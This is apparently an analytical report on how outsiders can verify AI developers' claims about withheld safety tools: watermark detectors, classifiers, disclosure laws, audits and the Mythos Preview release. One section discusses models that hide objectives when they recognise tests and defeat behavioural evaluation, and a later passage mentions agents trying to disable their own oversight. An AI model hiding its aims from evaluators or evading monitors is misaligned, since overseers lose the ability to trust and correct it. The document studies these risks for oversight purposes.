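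The system doesn't work directly for a withheld safeguard, because users need the public code to compute the hash. But an auditor could test a secret classifier and publish the hash of the program containing it. Users could then check that the same program had handled their requests. They would have to trust the auditor's opinion of the classifier, but wouldn't have to rely on the developer's claim that it was running.

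Each proof covers one answer, so a developer could provide proofs to paying customers and leave the safeguard off for contractors. The contractors could notice that their answers came without proofs, but the public could not.

### Staff and outcome data

The people who run a system often know whether a tool is on. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's 2022 watermark was ready but unused from people familiar with it who talked to the Wall Street Journal. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work for a wide range of claims. Unlike most technical methods, both have a long record in other fields. A short interview with the engineer who manages a classifier's settings could reveal more about where it runs than months of testing from outside. But staff can overlook things, as Anthropic's did with the contractors' platforms.

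None of these methods shows that a tool reduces harm. To show that, researchers need to compare what people do with and without the tool. OpenAI's decision to watermark eligible ChatGPT text only in the European Union makes a rough comparison possible. Researchers could ask students about cheating in anonymous surveys, in French schools and in French-speaking Swiss schools just across the border, before and after the watermark was introduced. If cheating fell only in France, the watermark might be the reason.

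Researchers could do such a study without OpenAI's permission, but they would need a large sample. If 30% of Swiss students and 25% of French students admitted to cheating, researchers would need about 1,250 students in each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for changes in school rules and for how few schools can use the detector.

### Claims that behavioural tests may be unable to settle

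Blind tests, red-teaming and most audits examine what a system does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence can't support some of the most important claims about AI models, such as that a model has no hidden objectives or that its most dangerous abilities stay within a certain limit.

A model that hides a property whenever it is being tested produces the same results as a model that doesn't have the property. Passing the test is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's belief about whether the model has the property. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help.

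Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't repeat the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and concluded that several call for evidence that outside testers can't currently obtain.

Their argument is strongest against a model that hides its objective perfectly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes 300 tests without revealing one.

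| How often a model with a hidden objective would reveal it | Belief after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 tests | 0.5% |
| Once in 1,000 tests | 7.6% |
| Never | 10% |

The word "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for a model that sometimes makes mistakes. The objection depends mainly on how reliably models recognise tests, and evidence from Anthropic suggests they are getting better at it. More realistic tests would therefore do more to answer the objection than a larger number of artificial ones.

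The argument matters much less for detectors. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can establish that a system has an ability, or measure its bias or robustness within set limits. "This detector flags 95% of unedited 400-token passages" is such a claim. A watermark detector applies the same formula to every text and cannot recognise a test. Self-assessment is harder, because Claude is both the safety tool and the model whose behaviour is in doubt.

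Outsiders can check a developer's report that its testers found no universal jailbreak for a safeguard, because it describes a past result. Testing can disprove the broader claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but it can never fully establish it, even if everything about the classifier were public, because there are too many possible attacks to try.

Secure enclaves, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs can establish which calculation took place, but not what its result means. This limit affects private safety evaluations most. For example, an enclave can prove that a particular model scored 20% on a secret biology test, so outsiders don't have to rerun the test to confirm the score, but it can't prove that the model tried its best.

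Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well. In their pilot, an outside tester would use an enclave to repeat three kinds of experiment. The first is to train a simple program, called a linear probe, to read a property such as an intention to refuse from the model's internal activity. The second is to alter parts of that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The third is to compare the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the tester would publish the results even if the experiments failed.

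There is some evidence that this could work. In one cited study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. But the researchers had access to the model's internal activity, which developers of private models rarely give outsiders.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the most serious objection to be that a probe might give consistent results without measuring the property that matters. They reply that agreement between three different methods is harder to get by accident or to fake. That is reasonable, though a developer that knew all three methods could still train a model to satisfy them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less.

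They also expect the simpler experiments to work in current enclaves only for models with about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The full set of experiments is not yet feasible for models with more than roughly 400 billion.

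## Who can hold a developer to its claims

An outsider who catches a false claim still needs someone with the power to act on it. Under a widely used definition of accountability, published in 2007 by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

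Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, because publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to examine it. Anthropic was transparent when it reported that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors. It is accountable for the lapse only if somebody can demand its reasons, decide whether they are good enough and act on that decision.

Several laws and one voluntary agreement give someone part of that power:

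| Arrangement | Who can demand answers | What they can see | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | The developer's records and its detector | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The state attorney general, and city and county lawyers | A detection tool open to everyone | $5,000 for each day of a violation |
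| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Published safety plans, and confidential summaries of some risks | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| US consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | Internal evidence for a claim | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The White House | What the companies agree to show | No legal penalty |

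### The EU's rule on marking and detection

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make sure people can detect that the content is AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that a developer has to mark AI-generated content and also make a means of detection available to the people who may be exposed to it. A company that watermarked its text but kept the detector entirely to itself would therefore break the law.

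The Commission exempts computer code and very short outputs, such as single words and captions, from the rule. It also treats grammar correction and translation as minor changes that need no mark. When Claude translates a novel and marks every page, Anthropic is doing more than the Commission asks. These exclusions may be part of what OpenAI means by "eligible" text, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

Most of the practical detail is in the Commission's voluntary code of practice. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Developers can therefore use it to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's list, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part on marking and detection by 18 November. SpaceX, which develops the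 Grok models, is not on the list. The same law applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show compliance another way, and they can expect more requests for information.

The European Commission's code requires the detector to be free, except that developers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Anyone who checks a file or a passage must be able to download a digitally signed record of the result. If a school accuses a student based on a detector's result, the student could ask to see that record and use the hash in it to confirm that the school tested the right essay.

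If a company closes down, or drops its detector without replacing it, it has to hand the detector to the authorities. OpenAI could withdraw its 2023 detector without giving it to anyone, but it couldn't do the same today with a watermark detector covered by the code.

Signatories also have to measure their detectors' error rates before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. They must test on both marked and unmarked content of varying length and subject. Regulators can ask for compliance records and access to the detector. But the code doesn't require developers to publish the error rates, and regulators have to keep trade secrets confidential. Anthropic may therefore have to show regulators the false positive rate that it hasn't given to teachers.

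The Commission's AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, where one company makes both the model and the product. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to outweigh the loss of some customers who dislike watermarks.

### Whether a detector for approved users complies

The transition period ended without a public detector for ChatGPT's or Claude's text. On the day it ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

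An image detector limited to approved users would not normally comply with the code. A detector for free-form text can have this limit under the code's temporary exception for less reliable watermark detectors, as long as the developer gives access to verified experts with a legitimate need.

OpenAI and Anthropic can easily argue that text detection is less reliable. It is harder to judge whether they admit enough experts. OpenAI decides on applications case by case, while the code's list of expert users includes educational and research organisations. If OpenAI turned down a university that wanted to check essays, the university would have good grounds to complain.

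The argument for restricting access may also weaken. Mistral opened its text detector to everyone on 2 December, while warning that it could make mistakes. If people use that detector for a year without much harm, other developers will find it harder to argue that the public can't be trusted with one.

Restricted text detectors probably comply for now, provided that the experts on the list actually get access. The Commission approved the code with the exception for text in it and plans to supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code, so it would be odd for the AI Office to fine a company for using that exception properly. However, under the code's own terms, signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The guidelines also require detection for people exposed to the content, who are mostly not experts, and a court could decide that the exception goes too far.

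Anthropic's position in the first months is more doubtful. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) reported on 11 August that the company had not yet published its detection tools. The transition period covered only systems on the market before 2 August, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If no outside expert could check that model's text at the time, marking the text was not enough. Anthropic could reply that Opus 5.5 was a new model inside an existing product, and that the transition period applies to products.

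Regulators may find accuracy even harder to judge than access. The code requires a watermark for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, a length at which OpenAI's detector misses about one unedited psychology passage in five. Developers must also ensure that detection withstands common changes, including synonyms and paraphrasing, but only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. To prove a violation based on a detection rate of 17% after someone replaces a quarter of the words, the AI Office would probably need to show that an established alternative does much better on the same texts. No independent comparison has settled whether one does.

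By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. For example, they could build a shared detector or add a public marker to the content showing which company's detector to use. A journalist with an anonymous text may now have to apply to several companies and try each detector.

### California's free detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must give the public a free tool for checking whether their systems made or altered an image, a video or an audio recording. The legislature postponed the law's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August, the day the EU's rule began to apply.

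The law does not cover text, so it would not have required OpenAI to release its watermark detector or Anthropic to open Claude's. For images, developers may place reasonable limits on access, but only to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their AI system, so a general appeal to security is not enough.

The penalty is small for a large company. At $5,000 a day, a developer that failed to offer the tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million for that violation. The law also sets no minimum accuracy for the tool. But its central requirement is easy to enforce, because anyone can visit a website and see whether the tool is there.

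### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers claims that are much harder for outsiders to check. Large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is complying with its framework.

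Catastrophic risk here means roughly the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a bioweapon classifier could therefore break the law, while one about a detector for student essays almost certainly couldn't.

A statement made in good faith is also exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment was too favourable because nobody writing it had considered the contractors' platforms. That looks like an honest mistake, so the argument would be about whether it was reasonable to overlook traffic from some 50,000 people. The exemption is sensible because a company that risked a fine for every error would have less reason to look for its mistakes and report them.

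Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the type of information they removed, justify removing it as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good model for withheld safety tools because readers learn that something is missing and why, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true.

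Some information goes only to officials. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. This protection matters for withheld tools because staff may be the only people who know that a safeguard is off.

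New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report, and up to $3 million for later ones.

Fines of this size alone may not deter a large company. If a false claim about a safeguard brought in $10 million of business, a $1 million fine would leave the company $9 million ahead, even if investigators were certain to catch it. Damage to the company's reputation, and evidence from the case that people suing it could use, could matter more.

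### Deceptive claims and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims about any safety tool, including a text detector. A claim is deceptive under US law if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Companies must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

In 2025, the FTC applied these rules to Workado, a company that had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. The FTC's order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. It did not include a fine, but breaking an FTC order can lead to one.

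Anyone could test Workado's detector because it was on sale. The public can't test a withheld tool, but FTC investigators could still require the developer to hand over its internal test results.

The harder part would be showing that the claim affected customers. OpenAI called its text watermark "highly accurate" in 2024, when nobody outside the company could use it, but probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT for that reason. A hospital might well choose a chatbot because its developer promised a safeguard against harmful medical advice, so a false promise of that kind would make a much stronger case. Precise claims are also easier to challenge than vague ones, because a figure like "98% accurate" can be wrong by a known amount. This gives a cautious company a reason to publish fewer numbers.

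The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and adds no law to enforce its commitments. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

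The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply. Hiring an auditor is also easy to verify but proves little, since a company could meet the deadline with a narrow contract that excludes its classifiers. The accord would make companies more accountable if the auditors reported to someone other than the company paying them, and that person could act on a bad report.

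The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could treat a company that advertised outside audits it didn't have the same way. But the FTC would have to decide to bring the case, and the AI companies made their promises to the same administration that oversees the FTC.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so the framework's promises matter. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs its own decisions. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

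Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying competitors' existing commitments. The gap between the median and the best combined score was widest in governance, where they were 20% and 75%.

The governance scores are the most relevant to withheld safeguards, because outsiders who can't inspect a safeguard need to know whether anyone independent inside the company inspects it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

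These scores rate written commitments. A company may test its safeguards carefully without having promised to, or make a promise and ignore it. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based their standard largely on earlier work that one of them had led, and another group might weight the criteria differently. But they published their reasoning, so readers can challenge any score, and a different weighting is unlikely to raise 18% to a good score.

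Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can't easily break its promise. SB 53 makes this problem worse in one respect, because a company can be fined for missing a monthly classifier test it committed to, but probably can't be if it promised only to test "as appropriate." They add that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

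Some companies have also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. California now requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. A poor justification may not be illegal, but critics can at least see the change and respond.

Several frameworks include clauses that let a company judge its risks against those its competitors are already creating. If one company drops a safeguard, a second could argue that dropping its own adds little danger, and a third could point to both. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the EU's AI Office has told companies they may invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and proper procedures.

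### What to disclose about internal models

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should disclose about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Their proposal covers models that are also sold to customers, because the risk comes from what a model does inside the company. The safeguards around this work are among the hardest for outsiders to check, because customers never encounter them.

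They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The table shows roughly what each audience would get:

| Subject | For the public | For regulators or trusted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Test scores, and which public models the internal ones are related to, after a short delay | The same relationships without the delay, and detailed figures on computing power |
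| Use | The general kinds of task | Which systems the models work on, and how independently |
| Safeguards | A summary, with redactions where needed | Details of particular monitors and classifiers |
| Governance | A summary of the rules | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

The division is only a guide, and Charnock and colleagues leave the exact split to developers until the risks of disclosure are better understood. That is practical, but it lets the company whose claims are in question decide how much the public sees. A regulator could require a minimum level of disclosure that wouldn't reveal how to get past a safeguard, such as whether it runs on all internal work, when it was last tested and who tested it.

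The proposal includes four priorities for companies unwilling to answer everything. Developers should explain which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards they have, and what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. The question of how a company has tested its safeguards is in the full list but not among these four, so a developer could answer the short list by naming a monitor that has never caught anything.

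Security is a good reason to keep some details private, such as the exact signals that trigger an alert, because a misbehaving model might read about them and avoid them. But a developer reveals very little by saying that it monitors its agents for attempts to disable their own oversight. The security risk depends on what the developer discloses, so it rarely justifies saying nothing.

An honest report could also hurt a company's reputation by showing that its safeguards are weak or that its models work for days without supervision. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers can agree to keep such findings confidential, which may make companies more open with them. They also cite METR's warning that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining itself closely.

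Confidentiality is reasonable while a company fixes a fault, but much less so if nobody who knows about the fault can compel a repair. A private reviewer can ask questions and pass judgement, which meets two parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. If the reviewer can't publish the finding or take it to a regulator, the company may face no consequences. A confidential report to a regulator with the power to fine the company avoids this problem, even if the public learns only that the regulator has received it.

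Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify these reports, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That argument depends on someone being able to discover the truth, which is least likely for models used only inside the company. Giving outsiders access to models helps more than a written record alone. In an assessment published in May 2026, METR examined the risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It was the first such comparison across companies.

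## Whether partial disclosure serves safety or reputation

A company may let METR examine its internal models because it worries about the risks, wants to look responsible, or both. Outsiders seldom find out which, but they can still judge what a disclosure does for the public. For example, a newspaper can use Mistral's text detector even though Mistral wants customers to choose its models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment looks like an honest effort, but it misled readers by overlooking the contractors' platforms.

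Motive matters more for predicting what a developer will do next. A developer that publishes only what makes it look good will stop reporting on a tool when it starts to fail, which is when users most need the information.

### What would count as safetywashing

"Safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for gains in a model's general ability that a developer passes off as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability, so a company could report a better safety score without doing any safety work.

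A company is safetywashing only if it claims a larger contribution to safety than it makes. It can profit from a working safeguard, or keep a tool secret for a good reason, without safetywashing. The best evidence would be an internal document showing that staff knew a tool was poor while the company praised it. A company would also be safetywashing if it told customers a safeguard protected them while leaving it switched off. Advertising a text detector without giving its false positive rate is weaker evidence, because the company may only have been slow or careless.

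### What partial disclosure has done for safety

News of a working tool could encourage lawmakers to require one. OpenAI's 2024 statement came too late to do this in Europe, because the EU AI Act, which includes a rule on marking AI-generated content, had entered into force three days earlier. Aaronson's public lecture in November 2022 came early enough to influence the Act, but no documented link between the two has emerged.

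Aaronson's lecture helped rivals, since the watermarks that Anthropic and Mistral use both derive from the scheme he explained there. In its 2024 statement, OpenAI praised its own watermark but gave rivals no information about how to build one.

Disclosure has also drawn useful criticism where developers published details that critics could examine. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee needed textGrain's published method to find its weakness, and Rodriguez and colleagues needed OpenAI's model card to criticise its child-safety classifier. In 2024, critics could attack OpenAI's decision to withhold its text watermark, but they couldn't examine the tool.

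Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the clearest case of a developer making a claim that others could hold it to. It announced a programme to give selected organisations a model that finds security flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days, and it published its first figures after 45. For many unfixed flaws, it also published hashes of the details and promised to reveal the details after a fix. Anyone can then compute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had already written up the flaw in April.

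### What it has done for reputation

A developer that announces a detector can get credit the same day, but it has to deal with angry customers and false accusations only if it turns the detector on. While the detector is withheld, outsiders can't contradict the developer's figures, and people may start talking about the tool it has built instead of the protection its products lack.

Only part of this fits OpenAI's text watermark. OpenAI confirmed the tool on the day the Wall Street Journal reported on it, which looks more like a response to a leak than a bid for publicity. The coverage was also unflattering, and focused on OpenAI's failure to use the watermark. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* criticized the company for withholding the tool for nearly two years when all it had to do was turn it on.

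The argument about unchecked figures is stronger. Gizmodo repeated the 99.9% figure from internal documents and remarked that this would be far better than the stated performance of other detectors. Some of those detectors were on sale, so people could test them and find their faults. OpenAI's tool looked better partly because nobody could test it in the same way.

OpenAI's explanation also left out a reported commercial concern. According to Gizmodo, the company had reportedly held the tool back over concerns that close to a third of its users wouldn't like it. In a statement to Gizmodo, a spokesperson cited evasion, possible harm to non-English speakers and effects on the "broader ecosystem", but not the risk of losing customers. The reasons given may all have been sincere, but the incomplete list made OpenAI look more public-spirited than it was. This is reputation management, but it falls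 short of safetywashing because OpenAI never said that the unused watermark was protecting anyone.

### What the timing of text marking shows

Anthropic started marking Claude's text on 2 August 2026, the day the EU rule began to apply, as TechRepublic's *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* reported. Anthropic said it was making the change to comply with the law, and it made little effort to win praise for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* read the quiet help-centre notice as "a fair signal that this is compliance, not a new feature".

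OpenAI followed in October, but only in the EU, as a company worried about losing customers would. The law there now binds OpenAI's competitors too, so a customer who leaves ChatGPT to avoid the watermark should find that rival products have one too. In the United States, some rivals still offer unmarked text.

But a company worried mainly about false accusations would also have waited for the law and marked as little text as the law allowed, so the timing can't show which worry mattered more to OpenAI.

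Anthropic said it applied its mark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region, so the choice may be less generous than it looks. Google is the better example of a developer acting without legal pressure, since it was already marking Gemini's text in 2024. However, Google had less to fear from unhappy subscribers because most of its income came from advertising.

OpenAI's next steps could reveal more about its motives than the dates so far. If it began marking ChatGPT's text in countries that don't require it, while rivals there did not, fear of losing customers would look like a poor explanation of its choices. If it still marked text only in the EU after detectors became reliable enough for schools, its worry about false accusations would be harder to believe.

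### The backlash against Claude's watermark

For about two months, new Claude models marked their text while ChatGPT did not, a rough test of OpenAI's old fear. Some customers were angry. The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) quotes one person on X who objected that the EU "does not get to decide for the whole world", and another who suggested moving to open-source models. A third couldn't see why the mark would bother anyone except people who pasted Claude's text unchanged.

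According to 凤凰网, Business Insider found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark. It interviewed four former subscribers. Some of those who sent it proof of cancellation worried that clients would discover they had used AI on work such as a programming project. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month and said he was moving to Cursor and Grok. He feared that the watermark would appear on his own writing even if Claude had only translated it or corrected the spelling, which could cause trouble in workplaces and universities with strict AI rules.

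His worry is reasonable, because Anthropic accepts that a mark doesn't show who wrote a text. Still, Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement, and Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* found no evidence of material losses.

鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* (2026) asked in its headline whether a wave of cancellations had begun. It cited an outside tracker's estimate that revenue growth for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had slowed to 5.2% from more than 600% earlier in the year. But the tracker's data ended on Monday 10 August, the day the posts about cancelling began, so the data can't show how customers responded. Anthropic had also changed Claude Code's usage limits, and OpenAI's Codex was competing hard for the same customers.

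The public cancellations involve tiny sums. If 60 people each gave up a $100-a-month plan, Anthropic would lose $72,000 a year. The tracker put Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $15.1 billion. Even if a thousand others had left silently for each person who posted, the loss would be about $72 million, roughly 0.5% of that revenue.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's assurance, which came within a week of the announcement, before many subscriptions were due for renewal. Large businesses also take longer than individuals to change suppliers. Even so, nothing so far resembles the losses that OpenAI's survey of its users suggested. OpenAI may have feared losses that would never have happened, but in 2023 it had no comparable case to learn from.

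### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case because it is a whole model. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations as a defensive tool and withheld it from the public. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

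Anthropic withheld the model because an attacker could use the same skill to break into systems. It expected other developers to reach this level soon, so it wanted defenders to start fixing flaws first. It planned to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic also stood to make money. It promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

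Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no false positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduced from a press article, she said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image. She argued that the lack of even a limited release for independent evaluation kept experts from checking the company's claims, yet Anthropic could present it as a public service. Khlaaf has also accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

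Henry Ajder, an adviser on AI and deepfakes, disagreed. "I don't see this as security theatre," he said in the same article, adding that the claims appeared substantial.

Khlaaf and Ajder could both be right, since a model can be powerful even if its announcement is poorly supported. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, took roughly this position. They called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but complained that the public had seen only selected successes. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced where it is.

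Anthropic had a good security reason to hide the details of unfixed flaws. That reason doesn't apply to the share of the model's reports that were wrong, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from that figure.

Independent testing began soon after the announcement, but only by approved testers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah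 (2026) reported in May that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten.

These tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous. They don't resolve Khlaaf's question about false alarms, because false alarms matter less to an attacker, who needs only one approach that works, than to a defender, who has to read every report.

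Anthropic gave a partial answer on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and people had checked some of the results. Six independent security firms did most of the checking.

| Findings in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
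| Real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

About one in eleven of the checked reports was wrong. That would be a good result for a tool that scans so much code, but people had checked only 28% of the serious findings, and Anthropic didn't say whether it had picked them at random. If only half of the 4,450 unchecked findings were real, the share of real flaws would fall from 91% to about 61%.

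The update also supports the complaint about a highlight reel. In April, Schneier and Lie cited 89% agreement between contractors and the model on how severe flaws were, based on 198 ratings. In the larger check, people confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% of the flaws that turned out to be real. The two measures aren't identical, but readers who relied on the April figure would probably have trusted the model's ratings too much.

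People outside Anthropic had mixed experiences with the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the findings were noisy and needed heavy checking, and that running the model continuously could cost $500,000 a year per employee. Tenable sells security software, so it has a reason to stress the limits of a possible substitute.

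*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the model found one vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg, curl's developer, had signed a contract for access to the model and then waited for weeks without getting it. He concluded, as quoted on bubbles.town, that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find. But Stenberg made the comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf had asked for, while Anthropic's update still compared Mythos Preview mainly with other AI models.

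Finding flaws reduces harm only if somebody fixes them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and the lack of patches weird. He objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details, and said it was simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He was right to want the data, but without it he couldn't be sure that Mythos was no better, and Mozilla's results suggest that it was.

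Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The low number of patches is therefore weak evidence about whether the flaws were real. But in the first weeks the public had gained much less protection than "thousands of vulnerabilities" suggested. Mozilla's fixes and the 75 patches still improved safety, so the project doesn't fit the definition of safetywashing, however much it helped Anthropic's reputation.

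Anthropic's reason for withholding the model became harder to defend in June. On 22 May, the company had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like this. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced one for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

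Anthropic said from the start that a general release would follow better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with classifiers that hand risky questions to a weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These facts weigh against the cynical view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger in April and released the model when it was ready to sell it. But because Anthropic didn't say in advance how strong the safeguards had to be, outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved and how far the company relaxed its standard.

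Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws. After stressing the model's danger while withholding it, Anthropic played down the danger of a bypass when it wanted to keep selling the model. Both claims may be accurate, but each suited the company's interests at the time.

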